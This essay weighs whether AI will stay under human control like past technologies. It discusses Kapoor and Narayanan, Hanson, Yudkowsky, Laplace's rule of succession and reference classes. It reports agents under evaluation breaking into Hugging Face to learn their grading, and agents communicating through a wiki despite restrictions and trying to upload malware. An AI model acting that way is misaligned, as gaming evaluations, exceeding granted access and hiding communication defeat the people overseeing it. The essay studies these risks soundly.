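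Gwern seems to have been right about the economics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says that today's AI companies are building agents because their users want them. Gwern was only partly right about learning. Developers of today's agents start with a model that has learned to predict text, which is closer to Gwern's idea of a tool, and then train it further by rewarding successful actions.

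Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They write that if a person must approve every action, either that person will start approving without checking or a less safe competitor will win. They also expect that companies will be tempted to give AI larger tasks to do from beginning to end, which makes its work harder to follow. But they think the risk of costly mistakes will hold companies back, with some help from regulation.

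Kapoor and Narayanan's own examples suggest that businesses have good reason to stop an agent from annoying their customers, but less reason to stop it from harming strangers. Self-driving cars are a favourable case because everyone notices a crash and knows whose car it was. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety because much of the harm fell on other people, and they say this ended only when regulation made the companies pay for it.

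#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet while OpenAI was evaluating them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed this and similar cases in the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* and revised their position.

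They now say they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating AI.

This last admission shows that the core of their thesis was not a tautology. They had written in 2025 that AI's risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but agents caused harm at Hugging Face during an evaluation. The incident also bears on the idea that people decide how much power a system gets, because nobody had decided to give these agents access to Hugging Face's systems, which they gained through their skill at hacking.

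Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incident supports other parts of their view. Existing control methods would have prevented it. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely while the harm was still fairly small. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect warnings before anything much worse happens. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and would rather see additional spending go to control than to alignment. But they no longer make control sound easy. They write that as agents become more capable, people will be able to control them only by investing enough in control methods.

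The agents seem to have aimed only for a good score, a goal their developers had in effect given them. This makes them a poor example of a new species trying to survive. But they were not tools in the narrow sense either, since they acted in ways their users had not chosen.

Around the same time, it emerged that other OpenAI agents, also under evaluation, had used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository to try to upload malware. AI safety researchers mostly see such incidents as alignment failures, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Cybersecurity specialists mostly blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point, but see the incidents mainly as a security problem.

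On that reading, the incidents count most heavily against the second of their three arguments, that businesses have reasons to keep oversight. OpenAI did not use known ways of controlling its agents, though it could have.

### Keeping AI a tool by choice

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accepts that AI may not remain a tool and argues that people should make sure it does. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three can still be extremely useful. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, may do this far better than any person but can do nothing else. Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools of this kind and, at least for now, to avoid building systems with all three properties.

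He doesn't expect companies to do this voluntarily, because the combination is what would let AI replace human workers and is therefore worth the most money. So he proposes legal limits on the computing power used for the largest systems, and strict liability for developers who combine the three properties.

Kapoor and Narayanan also say that people *should* remain in control of AI, but they oppose drastic restrictions, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies and make society less resilient. Aguirre thinks that without such restrictions, companies will build autonomous systems that nobody can control. He treats "AI is a tool" as a goal that people can still fail to reach.

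## Should AI be expected to behave like past technologies until shown otherwise?

A better argument for reassurance relies on the whole history of technology and doesn't need any single comparison or the premise that AI is a tool. People have feared many inventions, and some did great harm, but none escaped human control. We should therefore expect AI to stay under control too, and anyone who thinks AI is different has to show why.

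The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Risk Again*, comes close to this argument. He accepts that an AI system could in principle gain power suddenly and turn against its owners, but is disappointed that so many people think it likely, "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience". He adds that fears of automation have come in bursts about every thirty years since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive new machines led many people to fear, wrongly, that all human work would soon disappear.

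Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker claim. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they describe their framework as a "historically grounded default" for thinking about a technology's effects on society, to compare with accounts that treat AI as exceptional. They argue separately that people can keep AI under control, rather than inferring it from the historical record. But other people can easily extend the default to the question of control.

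The starting point matters a great deal. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and the sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Evidence that strong is rare, so two people who start this far apart may read the same research for years and still disagree.

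### What can we infer from a clean record?

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for such cases, the *rule of succession*. If an event has not happened in any of n past cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2).

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the two assumptions behind the formula. The event has the same unknown chance, p, in every case, and before we have seen any cases, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n cases without the event, low values of p become more likely, because a high value would probably have produced the event at least once. To get the chance for the next case, we average p over all its possible values, giving each value a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that it would produce a clean record:

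∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result for AI depends on which past cases we count:

| Past cases | n | Chance that the next one escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Important technologies of all kinds | 30 | 1/32, or about 3% |
| General-purpose technologies (steam power, electricity, computing) | 3 | 1/5, or 20% |
| Technologies that could pursue goals as well as people can | 0 | 1/2, or 50% |

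Even the most favourable row gives a 3% chance of losing control of AI, which would be alarming. A clean record of thirty cases also can't rule out a real danger. If each technology had a 2% chance of escaping human control, there would be about a 55% chance that all thirty stayed under control.

The 50% in the last row is no more trustworthy, because it comes entirely from the assumption that every value of p is equally likely. By the same reasoning, the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, would have had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that the rule usually makes unprecedented events look too likely. It proposes taking the starting chance from related cases or common sense instead. If that chance is 1/M, the formula becomes 1/(n + M).

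Suppose we start at 1%, so that M is 100. The chance is then exactly 1% after no cases, just under 1% after three and 0.8% after thirty. The result now depends almost entirely on the starting 1%, which did not come from the record, and hardly at all on the number of past technologies.

In his best-known example, Laplace calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds of another one tomorrow were about 1.8 million to one. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule assumes near-ignorance about how often something happens and does not justify that assumption. We know why steam engines stayed under control, so it makes more sense to ask whether the same reason applies to AI than to count steam engines.

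An even bigger problem for the argument is the assumption that p is the same in every case, as if the steam engine, penicillin and an AI agent were tosses of the same coin. One reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected to using the rule to predict when AGI will arrive, because progress makes AGI more likely each year. The chance of losing control may also rise with progress if more capable systems are harder to control.

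### Which past cases should we count?

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of an accident can look at drivers in the same city, drivers of the same age or owners of the same kind of car. The driver belongs to all three groups, and each has a different accident rate.

The philosopher Alan Hájek discussed this problem, which arises whenever the probability of something changes with the way we classify it, in a 2007 paper, *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Many philosophers had thought it affected only people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argued that the main rival theories have their own versions of it. His answer was that a probability is always relative to some condition. On that view, 3% and 50% can both be correct answers to different questions about AI. Hájek conceded that this doesn't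 tell us which of them to act on.

An insurer can manage the problem of choosing which past data to use. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a different choice might change the estimate for a driver by about 20%. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can check its groups against thousands of claims, while superhuman AI would arrive only once.

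#### Reference class tennis

When nobody can check the choice, people tend to choose the reference class that suits them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained about this to Hanson in an online discussion about when AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that analogies to the past "tend to be chosen after the analogizer has already decided" what the result should be.

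Yudkowsky later called the resulting exchange "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a match with three players:

- A commenter on the forum LessWrong classed the idea that AI will suddenly transform the world with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. On this view, nothing will happen.
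- Hanson classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He calculated that in the next such period the economy would double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Anyone who had expected things to go on much as before would have been badly wrong both times.

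Hanson's view poses a particular difficulty for the default assumption that AI will behave like past technologies, because he takes history seriously and still doesn't predict a normal future. In *AI Risk Again*, he expects that if past trends continue, within the next few centuries the world economy will begin to double every few months or faster, most likely because of AI. He is reassuring about control but, unlike Kapoor and Narayanan, not about the pace of change.

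Yudkowsky accepts predictions from past cases when those cases closely resemble each other and the new one, as a student's essays do. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before. Yudkowsky argues that self-improving AI and the invention of agriculture are not similar enough for this kind of prediction. Hanson replied in the comments that his projection was only one of many arguments he had made, and that he had never tried to end the discussion with it. He suggested comparing the concepts each side relies on, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", by how well they have worked in earlier predictions.

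Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, defends the use of several classes at once. Some are more plausible than others, and putting numbers on all of them makes it clear which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. These are some of the results for human extinction within fifty years of the arrival of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
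|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far, judged by their worst incidents | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Species that met a newly arrived, more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The row for earlier inventions puts the argument from the record into numbers, and its average is higher than those of two other rows. Freitas-Groff explains that this estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, because no invention has ever caused human extinction, and also calls the estimate from AI incidents tenuous. Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle the dispute, but it counts against being certain of either outcome.

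Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that "there is no reference class" for existential risk from AI. In their view, we can't learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people could lose control of superintelligent AI. They were criticising people who want governments to act on high estimates of the risk, but their objection applies equally to a low estimate based on the history of technology. If they are right, their own default assumption that AI will behave like past technologies can't be used to estimate the probability of losing control.

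### Would the record be any different if AI were dangerous?

We can also test the argument without choosing a class, by asking how probable the record would be on each side's view. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on that hypothesis. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI is dangerous ÷ probability of the evidence if AI is safe)

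Here "dangerous" means that AI agents will at some point escape human control for good, and "safe" means that they won't. Suppose someone begins with a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. The evidence is that thirty earlier technologies, from the steam engine to penicillin, stayed under control. None of them could choose its own actions, so they would have stayed under control whichever hypothesis is true. The record has a probability of about 1 in both cases:

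1/4 × (1 ÷ 1) = 1/4

The odds are still 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. The record of past technologies also gives no evidence about whether AI will become an agent at all, since steam engines would have behaved the same way whatever AI turned out to be.

The record may also reflect how careful people were, since they built safety valves and tested drugs. We can allow for this by making the record slightly less probable if AI is dangerous, say 0.95 instead of 1. The chance that AI is dangerous then falls from 20% to about 19%.

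This calculation assumes that earlier technologies could not act on their own, which nobody disputes. It leaves open whether AI agents will escape, so it does not assume that the sceptic is wrong. It also does not show that AI is dangerous, since someone who began with an estimate of 0.12% would stay at about 0.12%.

### Machines that already acted on their own

Some past systems have acted without waiting for people, and including them makes the record of past technologies much better evidence about AI. A computer worm, for example, is a program that copies itself between machines without anyone's help. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he meant to spread quietly. When it found a computer that already had a copy, it installed another one time in seven. The copies accumulated until the machines became extremely slow. The worm reached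 an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and Morris could not call it back. Researchers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes within days. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, before anyone could react.

Automated trading has gone wrong just as quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

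Self-driving cars have killed people. In March 2018, an Uber test car whose safety driver was not watching the road hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests, and the cars had no ability to prevent that.

The claim that "no technology has ever escaped human control" is true only if escaping means escaping for good. Morris lost control of his worm within hours of releasing it, and Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for most of an hour. People regained control in these cases, which is better evidence for the sceptics than any number of examples like the steam engine.

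People regained control of these systems because the systems could not understand that anyone was trying to stop them and did not change their methods in response. Researchers could take their time studying the Morris worm because it stayed the same. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was harder to remove because its makers kept releasing new versions to get around the defences, and it survived on some computers for years. An AI agent that could rewrite its own code might be able to get around defences without its makers' help.

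Earlier systems also followed rules that somebody had written, so engineers could look for the faulty line. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but worries that the word "normal" implies that AI behaves in ways people understand. He argues that programmers could assume for generations that the computer was logical and the mistake was their own, but that they no longer can with large AI models. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and outsiders could only guess why.

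#### How much do these cases change the odds?

We can illustrate this with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose ten autonomous systems have operated and none has escaped permanently. Suppose also that they were about as capable as the AI agents people worry about. Each might then have had a 20% chance of escaping if such agents are dangerous and a 1% chance if they are safe. But if the systems were much simpler, like worms and trading programs, they would have been unlikely to escape even if capable agents are dangerous, so we might put that chance at 3% instead of 20%.

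| Clean record of | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | A 20% chance of danger becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 technologies that could not act | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 simple autonomous systems | 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 | 17% |
| 10 systems as capable as the agents in question | 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 | 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 | 3% |

Ten closely matching cases would therefore be much stronger evidence than any number of technologies that could not act. Our current evidence is roughly that of the middle row. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to the bottom row, but the evidence from them is mixed. They got past the limits their developers had set, which is more likely if agents are hard to control, but people then stopped them, which is more likely if agents are easy to control.

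The worms and crashes described here can't be used to estimate how often programs fail, because they are famous for having gone wrong. A fair count would also include the many trading programs that never made the news.

It is also hard to extrapolate from small failures to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers can do this for asteroids, using thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. This works because asteroid impacts are purely physical events, which AI incidents may not be. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist people would cause no small incidents beforehand, so years without incidents would be weak evidence against that particular danger.

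### Why start from the past at all?

A defender of the default can reply that we need some starting assumption. Every new technology can do something that no earlier one could. The telephone, for example, was the first machine to carry a voice between cities. If pointing out a difference were enough to set history aside, people could justify any fear of any invention. Even Yudkowsky accepts that it may be time to walk away from someone who begins with an improbable idea and offers no positive evidence for it.

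People also tend to think their own time is exceptional. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter that whatever change people are living through will feel bigger than the changes they have already adapted to. Hanson recalls claims during the dotcom boom that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies. People would probably feel that AI is different whether or not it is, so the feeling shouldn't be trusted, but it isn't evidence that AI is ordinary either. Kapoor and Narayanan first attributed the sense that AI is arriving unusually fast to this bias, but later decided that the bias was only a small part of the explanation.

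A list of mistaken fears also leaves out the dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, both of which killed a great many people. Anyone who wants to infer from past fears that the current fear about AI is mistaken needs to count both kinds of error.

Expecting AI to behave like past technologies is still a sensible starting point for questions about work and institutions, where some of the causes that slowed earlier technologies clearly apply to AI. Even there, it gives only a general expectation. Kapoor and Narayanan note, for example, that AI companions surprised most observers. They also acknowledged in their exchange with Derek Thompson that this default does not extend to misuse.

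On control, it is fair to expect people who say AI is different to name the difference and give evidence that it matters. They have named one that anyone can observe, which is that AI agents choose their own steps. The evidence that this matters is incomplete, since no AI system has yet escaped for good. But earlier technologies stayed under control because they did not choose their own steps, so their record is not a reason to presume that AI is safe. People who expect AI to stay under control therefore need evidence about AI too, such as tests of whether limits on an agent's access hold.

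### The same calculation for a "new species"

When we compare AI to a more intelligent species, the estimate also depends mostly on the starting assumption. The best evidence for this comparison is that many large animals died out as humans spread around the world. The general form of Laplace's rule gives a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s events in n cases. If we count the spread of humans as one case in which a more intelligent species arrived and took control, the rule gives a two in three chance that AI takes control. If we start instead from a 1% chance, as we did for the technologies, the same case raises it only to about 2%.

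Comparing likelihoods gives a similar result. One hypothesis is that greater intelligence generally leads to control, in any kind of thing that has it. The other is that humans took control for reasons peculiar to living things, which evolved to compete for food and territory. Both fit human history about equally well, so someone who gave the general hypothesis a 20% chance before thinking about mammoths should still give it about 20% afterwards. Freitas-Groff lists a related reason for doubting this class, that biological causes of extinction may differ from any that involve AI.

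Cases of great intelligence without an evolved drive to compete would be more useful. Hanson suggests large organisations as one such case in *AI Risk Again*. He regards them as "super-intelligences" compared with individual people, and says that people mostly keep them under control, although their leaders take some of the benefits for themselves. This counts only somewhat against the general hypothesis, because organisations consist of people, who did evolve to compete.

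AI agents themselves would be a closer match. If agents regularly tried to gain more access or money than their tasks required, even though nobody had told or trained them to, that would be evidence that intelligence generally leads to control. If capable agents rarely did so even when it was easy, that would be evidence against it.
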